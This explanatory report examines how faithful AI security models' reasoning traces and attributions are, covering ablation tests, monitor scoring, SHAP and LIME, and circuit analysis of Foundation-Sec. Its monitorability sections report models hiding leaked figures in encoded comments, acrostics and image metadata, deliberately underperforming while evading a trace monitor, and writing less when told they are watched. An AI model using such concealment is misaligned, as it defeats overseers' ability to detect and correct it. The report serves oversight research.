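Another family of tests, which Anthropic researchers developed, changes the trace itself. The tester saves a finished trace, cuts it off after the first quarter, and makes the model answer immediately. Repeating this at other points, including before the first word, shows when the verdict settles. If a model judges 100 scripts and gives the same verdict on 92 of them with no trace as with the full one, the trace changed at most eight verdicts, however detailed it was.

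The tester can also insert a mistake into the trace. For example, the tester changes a buffer's size from 64 bytes to 640, lets the model continue, and checks whether its verdict changes from "vulnerable" to "safe". Anthropic's *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* reported that models sometimes relied on their written reasoning and sometimes ignored it, depending on the task and the model's size.

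An unchanged verdict is hard to interpret, because the model may have rechecked the code and found that 64 was right. That good behaviour would be counted in the test as a sign that the trace didn't matter. A changed verdict does show that the model used the edited step, but the real cause may still be missing from the trace. For example, the planted comment might lead the model to write a plausible argument that the copy is safe, and that argument might then produce the verdict. The comment would then be missing from the trace even though every step in the trace mattered.

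Foundation-Sec's parameters are public, so anyone could run these edits on it. Doing so is the most direct way to learn whether the format penalty trained Cisco's model to use its reasoning traces or only to produce them.

### Predicting the answer to a changed input

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) turned this idea into a score called normalised simulatability gain. A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the first model's answer. It then guesses how the first model will answer a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. If *a*_without and *a*_with are the shares of correct guesses, the score is:

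gain = (*a*_with − *a*_without) / (1 − *a*_without)

Suppose a predictor correctly guesses 70% of a model's verdicts on slightly different scripts, and 79% after reading the model's traces. The gain is the share of the predictor's errors that the traces removed, which is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The paper found a positive gain for every model it tested. It also found signs that models' explanations contain information about the models that an outside observer lacks.

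*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used the score to study what happens when developers train models to write less. The team trained two Qwen3 models from Alibaba and one Olmo3 model from the research institute Ai2, using several methods that reward brevity. Most of the test questions asked for a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient had diabetes. The changed questions came from real records of similar people.

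| Model | Training method | Trace shortened by | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | Aim for a length given in the prompt | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Be shorter than other responses to the same problem | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Be shorter than other responses to the same problem | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The loss was only weakly related to the length of the traces, and much more closely related to how often a model gave the same answer when asked the same question again. Before the training, Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the others, and its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. After one version of the training, it answered "yes" for about half of the patients in the range just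 below. The traces still described glucose as the main risk, but the answers no longer followed it reliably, and the gain on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

The traces helped predict that a model would give the same answer again. But when the changed question led the model to change its answer, even the original models' traces made the predictor worse by 2 to 3 percentage points, while a perfect predictor would have gained 6 to 10 points. This is particularly bad for security users, because someone looking for a rewrite that evades a detector needs to know when the answer will change.

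The good results may also be limited to simple classification. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, using five predictors of different strengths. The original explanations didn't help the predictors more than reading the conversation alone. After training meant to improve them, the explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse. Sorting log entries into normal and anomalous resembles the classification tasks, while explaining why an agent chose a strange sequence of commands is closer to the open-ended ones.

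### Scoring a monitor

To measure monitorability, researchers usually have another language model, called a monitor, read the traces and look for one particular property. A common score multiplies the monitor's sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, by its specificity, the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone. Its name is g-mean squared, because the product is the square of the two rates' geometric mean:

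g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Suppose testers add the comment about the security team to 200 functions, and it changes the verdict on 40 of them. A monitor reads the traces and flags 30 of those 40, along with 16 of the other 160. Its sensitivity is 0.75, its specificity is 0.90, and its score is 0.675. A monitor that flags nothing would be correct on 80% of the functions but would score 0. Flagging half of the functions at random would score about 0.25.

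Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a version of this score that allows for answers that would have matched the hint anyway. In one test, a sentence added to a medical question claimed that most of the reader's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. In another, a user's messages or browsing history revealed the opinion the user wanted to hear. Training for brevity mostly preserved monitorability, even when traces became much shorter, though very heavy compression could reduce it. This makes sense, since one sentence is enough to disclose that a user's opinion influenced the answer.

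The results for GPT-6 Astra, the general model behind GPT-6 Cyber, are less encouraging. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes three kinds of test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a monitor, had to determine whether a change to the input influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra took, or whether its behaviour had a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task. When the monitor could read only the reasoning trace, Astra scored lower for most trace lengths than Sol had when it was the model being monitored, largely because Astra's traces were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty.

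In three of the tests, the gap mostly closed when Astra wrote longer traces. It remained in two others, one about destructive actions and one in which a patient's opinion might influence a medical answer. In both, changing the input shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in the trace looked independent of the change. Similarly, a trace might contain an argument that a copy is safe but no mention of the planted comment.

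A higher score doesn't always mean a more honest model. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because of a test in which both models secretly leaked confidential figures. Astra usually hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image metadata. OpenAI concludes that Astra was no less inclined to hide the leak but was worse at doing so.

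### Do the tests measure faithfulness?

Faithfulness tests infer a model's reasoning from its behaviour, because nobody can observe that reasoning directly. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that the field has no gold standard for checking these inferences when the model's real reasoning is unknown.

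In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) built tasks in which the output reveals some of the steps the model must have taken, then automatically labelled the traces for faithfulness. Their benchmark, BonaFide, has 3,066 traces from ten models on 13 tasks. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes one part of the benchmark, in which each question comes with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One of the six kinds of hint is presented as a security audit. The benchmark keeps only the traces whose final answer follows the hint, because the model probably used the hint in those cases. In a set of 1,016 such traces, 87.5% were unfaithful.

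That is far worse than most of Young's models did, but the questions, hints and labels were all different. An acknowledgement rate is of little use to a buyer unless the vendor also describes the test behind it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then checked whether existing metrics could separate the faithful traces from the unfaithful ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a metric ranks a randomly chosen faithful trace above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so guessing scores 0.5. Most metrics scored close to that, were heavily biased towards one label, and did worse on longer traces. The best score on whole traces was 0.70, meaning the metric would misorder three pairs in ten. The best score on individual steps was 0.59. Neither of the two best metrics did well outside its own setting, and both needed a lot of computation.

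*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared metrics with the judgements of experts who read the traces. On logic questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, random guessing had an F1 score of 35.4%. The method of cutting off the trace scored 48.6%, and adding mistakes to it scored 47.9%. The best method, a language model that read the trace and judged it, scored 77.7%. However, neither the experts nor the judging model could see the computation, and they may agree because both respond to how convincing the reasoning looks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for relying on plausibility in this way.

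In the metrics' defence, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that the "ground truth" in such benchmarks remains tied to specially constructed tasks. It also found that the metrics capture different aspects of faithfulness, so researchers should use several together. The first point limits how far Gur-Arieh and colleagues' result extends, but it isn't a reason to trust a metric that fails where the truth is known. A better defence is that measures such as simulatability gain, which score a model over many inputs, could rank models correctly even if no metric could identify which individual traces are faithful. However, an analyst reviewing a single alert needs to know whether that particular trace is faithful.

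### When the model needs its trace

Traces are most useful for oversight when a task is too hard for the model to do without them. The model then has to write out its intermediate results, and a monitor can look for them.

OpenAI tested this by giving models a programming task together with a secret mathematics problem. The models had to hide the problem's numerical answer in their code without a monitor noticing. OpenAI chose problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Sol nearly always failed some of the problems that it could usually solve without the programming task. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to both the trace and the actions always detected the extra mathematics. The monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier than noticing an unexpected plan. Still, the result suggests that Astra can't conceal long reasoning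 inside ordinary text.

Astra could hide its intentions much better when the secret task required little reasoning. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, which they could do without writing out any reasoning. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read only their reasoning traces caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's.

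Models can also do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured the problem length at which models solve half of competition mathematics problems without writing anything first. This was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, according to OpenAI's system card. The institute cautions that Astra's figure may be too high because Astra's training data may have included some of the problems.

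Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning trace. Testers gave models instructions about the trace, such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and lowercase letters. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. OpenAI doesn't know why this ability increased, but is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of traces during training.

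In security work, the value of a trace therefore depends on the task. A model may not need one to name the CWE category of a flaw, as Foundation-Sec's correct answers after "No" suggest. But at least a small model probably does need one to work out how data passes through six files to reach an unchecked copy, so the trace is more likely to contain the reasoning the model used.

### Evidence from security models and tasks

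There appears to be no published faithfulness or monitorability score for a model trained specifically for security. The closest direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who used general reasoning models. The ablation that changed some of DeepSeek-14B's verdicts also removed the statement identifying a vulnerability from 13 of the 27 traces that had contained one, more than ablating random directions did (*p* = 0.034). One would expect this if the stated reasons and the verdicts were connected. Li and colleagues regard the result as relevant to faithfulness but not as full validation of the traces.

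Across three tested models, a jury of OpenAI models marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A stricter version of the jury, which had to quote code for every condition the flaw required, accepted almost nothing. Two people given the same material agreed moderately well, so at least part of the problem lay with the jury and not with the traces.

The results most relevant to GPT-6 Cyber are those for Astra. OpenAI used the ExploitGym Honeypot to see whether knowing about a monitor changes what Astra writes. Astra rarely attacked the decoy on its own, so the testers told it to. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning traces caught every successful attack. When Astra was told that such a monitor was watching, the monitor caught substantially fewer, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. Astra also wrote much less, and some successful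 attacks at the highest reasoning settings had no trace. A monitor that also saw the commands still caught every successful attack. A company running a Cyber model should keep the command logs and treat the trace as additional evidence.

Customers may not receive much of the reasoning trace. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's service did not consistently return summaries of Astra's reasoning, and that up to 80% were missing in long simulated cyber tasks.

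Traces can also contain evaluation awareness, a model's stated belief that someone is testing it. This affects how reliable a good test result is. GPT-6 Cyber almost always left the Honeypot's decoy alone, but a model that recognises a decoy might behave differently towards a real server.

OpenAI measured evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested, by replaying 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions. The belief appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. In Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage, it appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

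The Honeypot itself prompted a lot of reasoning about tests and graders. Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol's also covered how the testers had built the decoy. OpenAI used another model to search the traces for runs in which such reasoning seemed to lead to the good behaviour, but acknowledges that this method can't show that the reasoning caused the behaviour. GPT-6 Cyber's extra training could have made this kind of reasoning more or less common than in Astra.

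A trace that never mentions a test is only weak evidence that the model didn't suspect one. In an article on models' reasoning about oversight, OpenAI warns that such reasoning may not stay legible in traces as training continues. A stated belief can also be wrong. In real incidents, other developers' models have called parts of their surroundings simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. A more informative experiment would remove, one at a time, the details that make the Honeypot look artificial and count how often GPT-6 Cyber still leaves the decoy alone.

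## Explanations that point to parts of the input

Changing an input and checking whether the verdict changes also works on a detector that writes no reasoning trace. Attribution methods build on this idea by scoring how much each token, log field or line of code contributed to the verdict. Tools usually display the scores as shading over the text. Security tools use attribution more than any other kind of explanation.

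### Deletion tests and LIME

A deletion test scores part *i* of an input by removing it and measuring how far the decision score falls:

attribution of *i* = *d*(whole input) − *d*(input without *i*)

In the invented PowerShell script, replacing `Invoke-Expression` lowered the score from 3.0 to −1.2, so the command name gets 4.2. Like ablation, this test can miss redundant evidence. If the script used the command on two lines, deleting either one alone might leave the score unchanged, in which case both would get 0.

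Deletion also damages the input. A line of C without its `strcpy` may not be valid code, and the detector probably saw little like it in training, so the score can fall simply because the input is unusual. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to perturbation methods in general.

LIME, a method from 2016, removes many random combinations of parts instead of one part at a time. It records the model's score for each altered version, then fits a simple formula to the results:

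*g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if part *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and versions close to the original count more in the fit. The fitted weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the attributions. The formula assumes that the parts' effects add up, which is often untrue of code. For example, a copy is dangerous only if a length check is missing.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP, the most widely used attribution software in malware detection, treats the parts of the input as the players and the model's score as the payout. For example, a tester could run the PowerShell script with every combination of its three indicators: the command name, the download and the instruction to start at login.

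| Indicators present | Decision score |
|---|---|
| None | −3.0 |
| Command name | 0.0 |
| Download | −2.4 |
| Login start | −2.4 |
| Command name and download | 2.4 |
| Command name and login start | 1.2 |
| Download and login start | −1.2 |
| All three | 3.0 |

If *v*(*S*) is the score when only the indicators in the set *S* are present, and *N* is the full set of *n* indicators, the Shapley value of indicator *i* is:

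φᵢ = Σ over *S* ⊆ *N* \ {*i*} of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

This is the average amount that the indicator adds to the score, taken over every order in which the indicators could arrive. The command name adds 3.0 when it comes first, 4.8 after the download, 3.6 after the login start and 4.2 after both. With three indicators, the weights for these cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3:

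φ(command name) = 3.0/3 + 4.8/6 + 3.6/6 + 4.2/3 = 3.8

The same calculation gives 1.4 for the download and 0.8 for starting at login. The three values add up to 6.0, the distance from −3.0 to 3.0. Deletion scores for the same script are 4.2, 1.8 and 0.6, which add up to 6.6 because deletion counts the indicators' joint effects more than once. Shapley values also handle repeated evidence better than deletion does, since two identical commands would share the credit.

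An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of indicators, which takes 8 runs for three indicators but more than a million for 20, so tools estimate the values from a sample of combinations. One estimator, KernelSHAP, works like LIME but weights the altered versions differently.

### Integrated gradients

Someone with the model's weights can use gradients instead of deleting parts of the input. A gradient measures how much the score changes when one of the numbers representing a token changes slightly. Gradients are fast to compute but can miss evidence that has already had its full effect. Suppose the score rises by 3 as an input number goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, although this input contributed 3 points.

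Integrated gradients solves this by starting from a neutral baseline *x*′, such as a row of padding tokens, and adding up the gradients on a straight path from there to the real input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*d*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 3 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 1.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 3. However, the answer depends on the choice of baseline, and most points on the path mix padding and code in a way that matches no real program.

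Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also needs the weights. It divides the final score among the components of the layer before, then repeats this layer by layer back to the input, keeping the total the same.

### Why attention is weak evidence

Attention weights are tempting to use because the model computes them anyway. If an attention head gives a weight of 0.6 to `strcpy`, a tool can shade that word darkly. But the weight is only one factor in what the head contributes:

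head output = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

Here *a*ⱼ is the weight on position *j*, and *v*ⱼ is the information the head would copy from it. A large weight on a position where *v*ⱼ is close to zero contributes almost nothing, and later layers may not use what the head copies. After the first layer, each position also contains information from other positions, so attention to the position of `buf` may have little to do with the word `buf`.

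*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) summarises two experiments from 2019 that made researchers doubt attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace found very different attention patterns that produced identical predictions, so a pattern is not the only possible explanation of an output, though the original pattern could still have played a part. Serrano and Smith's result is more damaging, because removing tokens with high attention often had little effect, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes changed the output drastically.

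*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a number-theory experiment, using patching to measure how much each input position affected a small transformer. The most influential position, the one for the prime number 31, received almost no attention. The position for 11 was among the two most attended but not among the ten most influential. Attention did correctly show that prime-numbered positions mattered in general, so it can be a rough guide to where to look.

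On text classification, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that Shapley methods did best, followed by gradients, and that attention alone was clearly weaker. To show that a verdict depended on a token, a tester has to change the token or the information the model takes from it.

### Methods tested on security classifiers

In *LEMNA*, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) presented the first attribution method designed for security classifiers. They argued that LIME's assumptions fail on security data, because neighbouring bytes of a program depend on each other and a small change can have an abrupt effect. LEMNA therefore fits a mixture of several linear formulas instead of one, and a constraint called fused lasso limits how much the weights of neighbouring features can differ:

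Σⱼ |βⱼ − βⱼ₋₁| ≤ *S*

The constraint makes the method treat adjacent bytes as a group, much as a reader reads "not worth the price" as one phrase.

The team tested LEMNA on a PDF malware classifier and on a network that finds where functions begin in compiled programs. Removing the five bytes that LEMNA ranked highest, out of sequences of up to 200, changed the function-finding network's answer in at least 75% of cases. Copying the top five features of one PDF into a file of the opposite class changed that file's classification 75% of the time. LIME did worse on every test, and on PDFs it was no better than choosing features at random.

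The explanations also helped correct mistakes. In one case, the network missed the start of a function because the bytes just before it usually appear in the middle of a function. The researchers added training examples with such misleading features replaced by random values. After retraining, the PDF classifier missed 10 malicious files instead of 28, and its false alarms fell from 13 to 5.

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, reached a less favourable view of LEMNA. They compared six methods on four systems: two for Android malware, one for malicious PDFs and one for flaws in C and C++ code. Their six criteria were:

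- accuracy: the score for the original verdict should fall quickly when a tester removes the top-ranked features
- sparsity: only a few features should get high scores, so that a person can check them
- completeness: the method should produce a usable explanation for every input
- stability: repeated runs should give the same result
- efficiency: an explanation should arrive without delaying the analyst
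- robustness: an attacker should not be able to separate the explanation from the verdict

The table gives averages over the four systems. The accuracy column measures how much of the original score remained as features were removed, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap of top features between runs | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
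| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 100% | 0.3 s |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 100% | 0.05 s |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 35% | 0.2 s |
| Plain gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 100% | 0.005 s |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 29% | 180 s |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 28% | 4.8 s |

Integrated gradients and LRP did best overall, and the researchers recommend LIME for anyone who can only query the model. LEMNA was less accurate than LIME on all four systems, including a PDF classifier much like the one in the original LEMNA paper. The two teams used different tests, and Warnecke and colleagues ran their own version of LEMNA with three linear formulas instead of the six that Guo and colleagues used. Still, the reversal suggests that a method's ranking depends heavily on who tests it and how. An attacker can manipulate explanations, and none of the six methods met the robustness criterion.

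LIME, SHAP and LEMNA also failed on completeness, mostly for harmless files, yet "safe" verdicts are the ones reviewers most need explained. These methods learn from altered versions of a file that change the verdict. Removing the few suspicious features from a malicious app makes it look harmless, but removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. For one of the Android systems, only 31% of harmless apps produced enough changed verdicts to work with, and for others the explanation could be all zeros.

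### Different methods, different answers

The methods disagreed even about simple cases. One program sets aside room for 50 characters and then uses `memmove` to copy 100 into it. LIME highlighted `memmove`, which causes the overflow, and marked an earlier call, `wmemset`, as evidence against a flaw. Integrated gradients marked `wmemset` as important evidence for a flaw. The detector may have been reacting to `wmemset`, so LIME's answer isn't necessarily the better description of the detector, even though a developer would prefer it.

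More recent work on language models has not found one method to be clearly best. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared ordinary KernelSHAP with a variant that works on log-odds, the scale of the decision score. The variant was significantly better when the researchers measured deletion effects in log-odds, but the two methods were indistinguishable when the researchers used probabilities. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% or 100%. A fall from 99% to 95% is 4 percentage points but 1.7 on the log-odds scale, about as much as a fall from 70% to 30%.

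The model was more confident when given only the top-ranked words from medical triage notes than when given the full text. The rest of the text must have been lowering the model's confidence, which a display of only the strongest evidence for a verdict would not show.

An explanation can be unstable because of the explanation method or because of the model, and the two causes call for different responses. LIME removes parts of the input at random, so its top features change between runs, and taking more samples should help. The model may also be fragile. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors get worse when someone renames variables or changes the formatting. If renaming changes a detector's score, a faithful attribution should change too.

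### Credit for features the model never uses

The Shapley formula does not define what it means for a feature to be missing. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, show how much the definition matters for Windows programs. Interventional SHAP replaces missing features with values from other files. This can combine one program's headers with another's contents, producing a file that could not exist. Conditional SHAP instead uses the average score of files that share the features still present.

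The conditional version avoids impossible files but can give credit to features the model never uses. Suppose a detector uses only the randomness of a file's bytes, which adds 4 points to the file's score. The feature table also includes three other measurements that always reveal the same randomness. Any one of the four is enough to predict the score, so conditional SHAP gives each of them 1 point. In general, *m* features that carry the same information each get 1/*m* of the credit.

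The credit given to an unused feature can even change sign between collections of files. For a detector that ignores file size, a large size gets positive credit if large files in the collection tend to be more random, and negative credit if they tend to be less random. An analyst could therefore see the same property described as suspicious one month and reassuring the next, although the detector has not changed.

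To test the theory, the researchers added an exact copy of each of 20 features. In one type of detector, the originals lost 49.5% of their credit, close to the predicted half, while accuracy stayed the same. The paper describes the detectors as fixed, but it also attributes some of the results to how each detector selected between identical features. If the team retrained the detectors with the copies, some of the credit may have moved because the new detectors actually used the copies. The mathematical argument does not depend on this experiment.

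### Shortcuts in the training data

Attribution has been most useful for finding shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in a dataset for reasons unrelated to security. Warnecke and colleagues found shortcuts in all four systems. The PDF classifier relied heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the harmless ones. JavaScript is a reasonable clue, but an attacker who avoids it might escape detection. The classifier also used the number of boxes the size of US letter paper, which has no obvious connection to malware. One Android system treated touchscreen support as a sign that an app was harmless.

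The same Android system also relied on sensible evidence, such as the permission to send text messages, which some malware uses to run up charges. Without the attributions, its high accuracy would not have revealed which evidence it used.

*VISION* (2025) describes a vulnerability in which a program used a value called `mode` to look something up without checking it first. The detector's attributions centred on `EPERM`, a standard error code, and assigned little influence to `mode`. *VISION* trains detectors on counterfactual examples to discourage such shortcuts.

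Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, measured how often attributions point to the real flaw. They scored each line's relevance *r* from 0 to 1 and set *g* to 1 for lines that contain the flaw and 0 for the rest:

alignment = Σ min(*r*, *g*) / Σ max(*r*, *g*)

Two small transformers, LineVul and CodeT5, detected vulnerable functions with F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93. Researchers used attention, integrated gradients and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to identify the lines that most influenced the verdicts. With all three methods, the alignment between those lines and the flawed lines was only 0.08 to 0.12. The researchers conclude that the models base most of their correct verdicts on lines without flaws.

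That conclusion is stronger than the measure allows, because alignment can be low even when a detector relies on the right line. If the flawed line in a 50-line function gets a relevance of 1 and every other line gets 0.2, the attribution clearly identifies the flawed line, but the alignment is only 1/(1 + 49 × 0.2), or 0.09. About four in ten of the vulnerable functions were also too long for the models, which received only the beginning, and that part may not have included the flawed line.

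In one of their examples, a detector correctly flagged a function with an unsafe `strcpy`, but its attention was mostly on other lines, including a call to `memcpy`, another copying function. In the training data, 766 of the 10,018 vulnerable functions contained `memcpy` and only 36 contained `strcpy`. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate `memcpy` with flaws. To support this, they would need to know how often `memcpy` appears in safe functions and whether removing the call changes the detector's prediction.

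A detector's confidence does not show whether it has found the right line. *UntrustVul* (Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that opens a file without checking whether the name is a link to another file. LineVul was nearly 100% confident that the function was vulnerable, but the line that opens the file received 8% of the attribution, while a line in a different branch received 27%. Another detector, SVulD, was 94% confident and ranked the correct line first. Across four detectors, confidence was almost unrelated to how well the highlighted lines matched the flaw.

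The researchers built a tool to find such warnings automatically. It looks for highlighted lines that neither resemble past vulnerable lines nor affect any line that does, and it achieved F1 scores of 82% to 94%. A bad highlight would start a developer in the wrong place, but the fault may be in the explanation rather than the detector, because LineVul's highlighting comes from attention.

### What a highlight leaves out

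Even an accurate highlight does not show how the model used a token. If a tool shades the variable `len`, the model's output may depend on a length check, on the lack of one, or on a learned association between that variable name and vulnerable functions. Many flaws are omissions, such as a missing check, and an omission has no token to highlight. A written explanation can describe a missing check, but it may not be the reason the model used.

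A positive or negative sign shows whether a token supposedly counted for or against the verdict. A tester can check the sign by removing the token and seeing which way the score moves. The signs are not always right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that SHAP scores for a model's internal features modestly predicted the size of their effects but did not reliably predict the direction.

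### AnomalyExplainer

*AnomalyExplainerBot* (Balasubramanian, Kankanamge and colleagues, 2025) describes AnomalyExplainer, a chatbot that shows people who read system logs both attention and attribution. It is built around RoBERTa, a small transformer that the team trained to label log entries as normal or anomalous. For each entry, users can open an attention display from BERTViz and word scores from Captum, a library of attribution methods. A program also averages the attention each token receives over all heads and layers, lists the top tokens, and warns if too much attention goes to the markers at the start and end of the text. OpenAI's GPT-4o turns the results into a conversation.

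In the team's test of the detector, RoBERTa labelled 99.6% of 500 entries correctly and found 91% of the anomalies. The 99.6% is less impressive than it looks, because another model, Falcon-7B, labelled 95.4% correctly without finding any anomalies. The team also measured how hard the explanations were to read, and the reports suited readers at late high school or early college level.

Thirteen people, only one of them a security analyst, then tried the chatbot. Most found its explanations helpful, but seven either did not use the attention and attribution displays or did not find them useful, partly because the displays often timed out. Users most valued the suggested actions and the reasons for an anomaly. Both came through GPT-4o, but RoBERTa had made the verdict, so a user could find the reasons convincing without learning anything about how RoBERTa reached it.

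Nobody tested whether the explanations were faithful. A basic test would be to remove the top five tokens from each anomalous entry, remove five random tokens from a copy of the entry, and compare how much the scores fell. The test set contained only about 23 anomalies, so this would have been quick, though a larger set would give a firmer answer.

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *NLLog*, went further with another log detector. It rewrites each log line as a readable sentence, such as a report that a storage system timed out while copying a block of data, and uses SHAP to rank the sentences behind a verdict. The team tested whether the top sentences mattered to the decision and how well the ranking held up when an attacker padded the log with ordinary events. They describe the ranked sentences as evidence, not as the cause of an incident, and have not yet tested whether the ranking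 helps analysts. The detector also ignores the order of events, so the ranking cannot show when harmless-looking events are suspicious because of their order.

### Models that write before they answer

Attribution is harder to apply to a model such as Foundation-Sec, whose reasoning trace is part of the input to its verdict. A sentence near the end of the trace, such as "this script is malicious", could receive most of the credit. If the tester keeps the trace fixed while deleting parts of the script, the scores will not reflect any influence the script had through the trace. The tester can instead have the model write a new trace for every altered script, but testing every combination of three indicators, with 100 runs per version, takes 800 runs to explain one verdict.

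Treating larger pieces of the input as units reduces the computation needed. In *Towards Explainability for Language Models in Security Testing*, Hadfield (2026) used only queries to estimate which reference documents a language model relied on when it wrote test cases for network software. The experiments covered FTP, an old standard for transferring files, and two invented protocols that the model could not have known from training. The explanations reflected the model's behaviour better than chance, but some were unexpected, and Hadfield thinks the method needs more tuning.

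## Tracing the internal components behind a verdict

Attribution can show that a command name mattered to a verdict, but not what the network did with it. To find that out, researchers patch or ablate individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but they have rarely done this with security models. In the closest study, from June 2026, Cisco security researcher Ryan Fetterman compared the company's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on classifying PowerShell scripts.

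Fetterman found that both models pass evidence that a script is malicious along a similar internal route. Cisco's model, Foundation-Sec, was more accurate on ordinary scripts but easier to fool with rewrites that preserved a script's behaviour. This result is more credible because it reflects poorly on Cisco's own product. Foundation-Sec had no training aimed at PowerShell classification, so any weakness came from more general training.

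### Pairs that share a suspicious command

Many commands that attackers use also appear in administrators' scripts. If a researcher compared random malicious scripts with random harmless ones, the heads that stood out might only be detecting those commands. Fetterman therefore started from 2,556 labelled scripts and paired malicious scripts with harmless ones of similar length that contained the same suspicious command or method.

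The pairing matters because patching finds only the components that handle the difference between two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the sentence "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the original locates the parts that handle the language. In Fetterman's pairs, the comparison largely excludes the shared command, but the scripts still differ in many other ways, such as the addresses they contact and the order of their steps.

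Of 380 candidate pairs, Fetterman kept the 293 in which both scripts received the right verdict before any intervention. This makes a changed verdict easy to interpret, but it leaves out the ordinary scripts that the model gets wrong. The pairs contain only 456 different scripts, so some appear more than once, and half the pairs involve the same download method.

### From an early head to Layer 12

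Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so L0H11 is head 11 in the first layer. An initial search pointed to a group of heads in Layer 0, especially L0H11, that respond early to signs of malice. Fetterman then tested narrower routes on all 293 pairs. The most compact route runs from L0H11 to three heads in Layer 12: L12H15, L12H5 and L12H4.

The outcome measure was the decision score for the malicious scripts, where a positive score means "malicious". Intervening on the compact route lowered the average score from 4.71 to 1.10. For a single script, that drop would lower the probability of "malicious" from 99% to 75%. The verdict changed in 87 of the 293 pairs (30%).

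| Command or method shared by the pair | Pairs | Average change in score | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DownloadFile` (saves a file from the web) | 146 | −4.84 | 20% |
| `DownloadString` (fetches text from the web) | 43 | −3.77 | 44% |
| `FromBase64String` (decodes text) | 35 | −1.19 | 37% |
| `IEX` (short form of `Invoke-Expression`) | 25 | −3.03 | 32% |
| `Invoke-WebRequest` (requests a page or file) | 19 | −1.92 | 47% |
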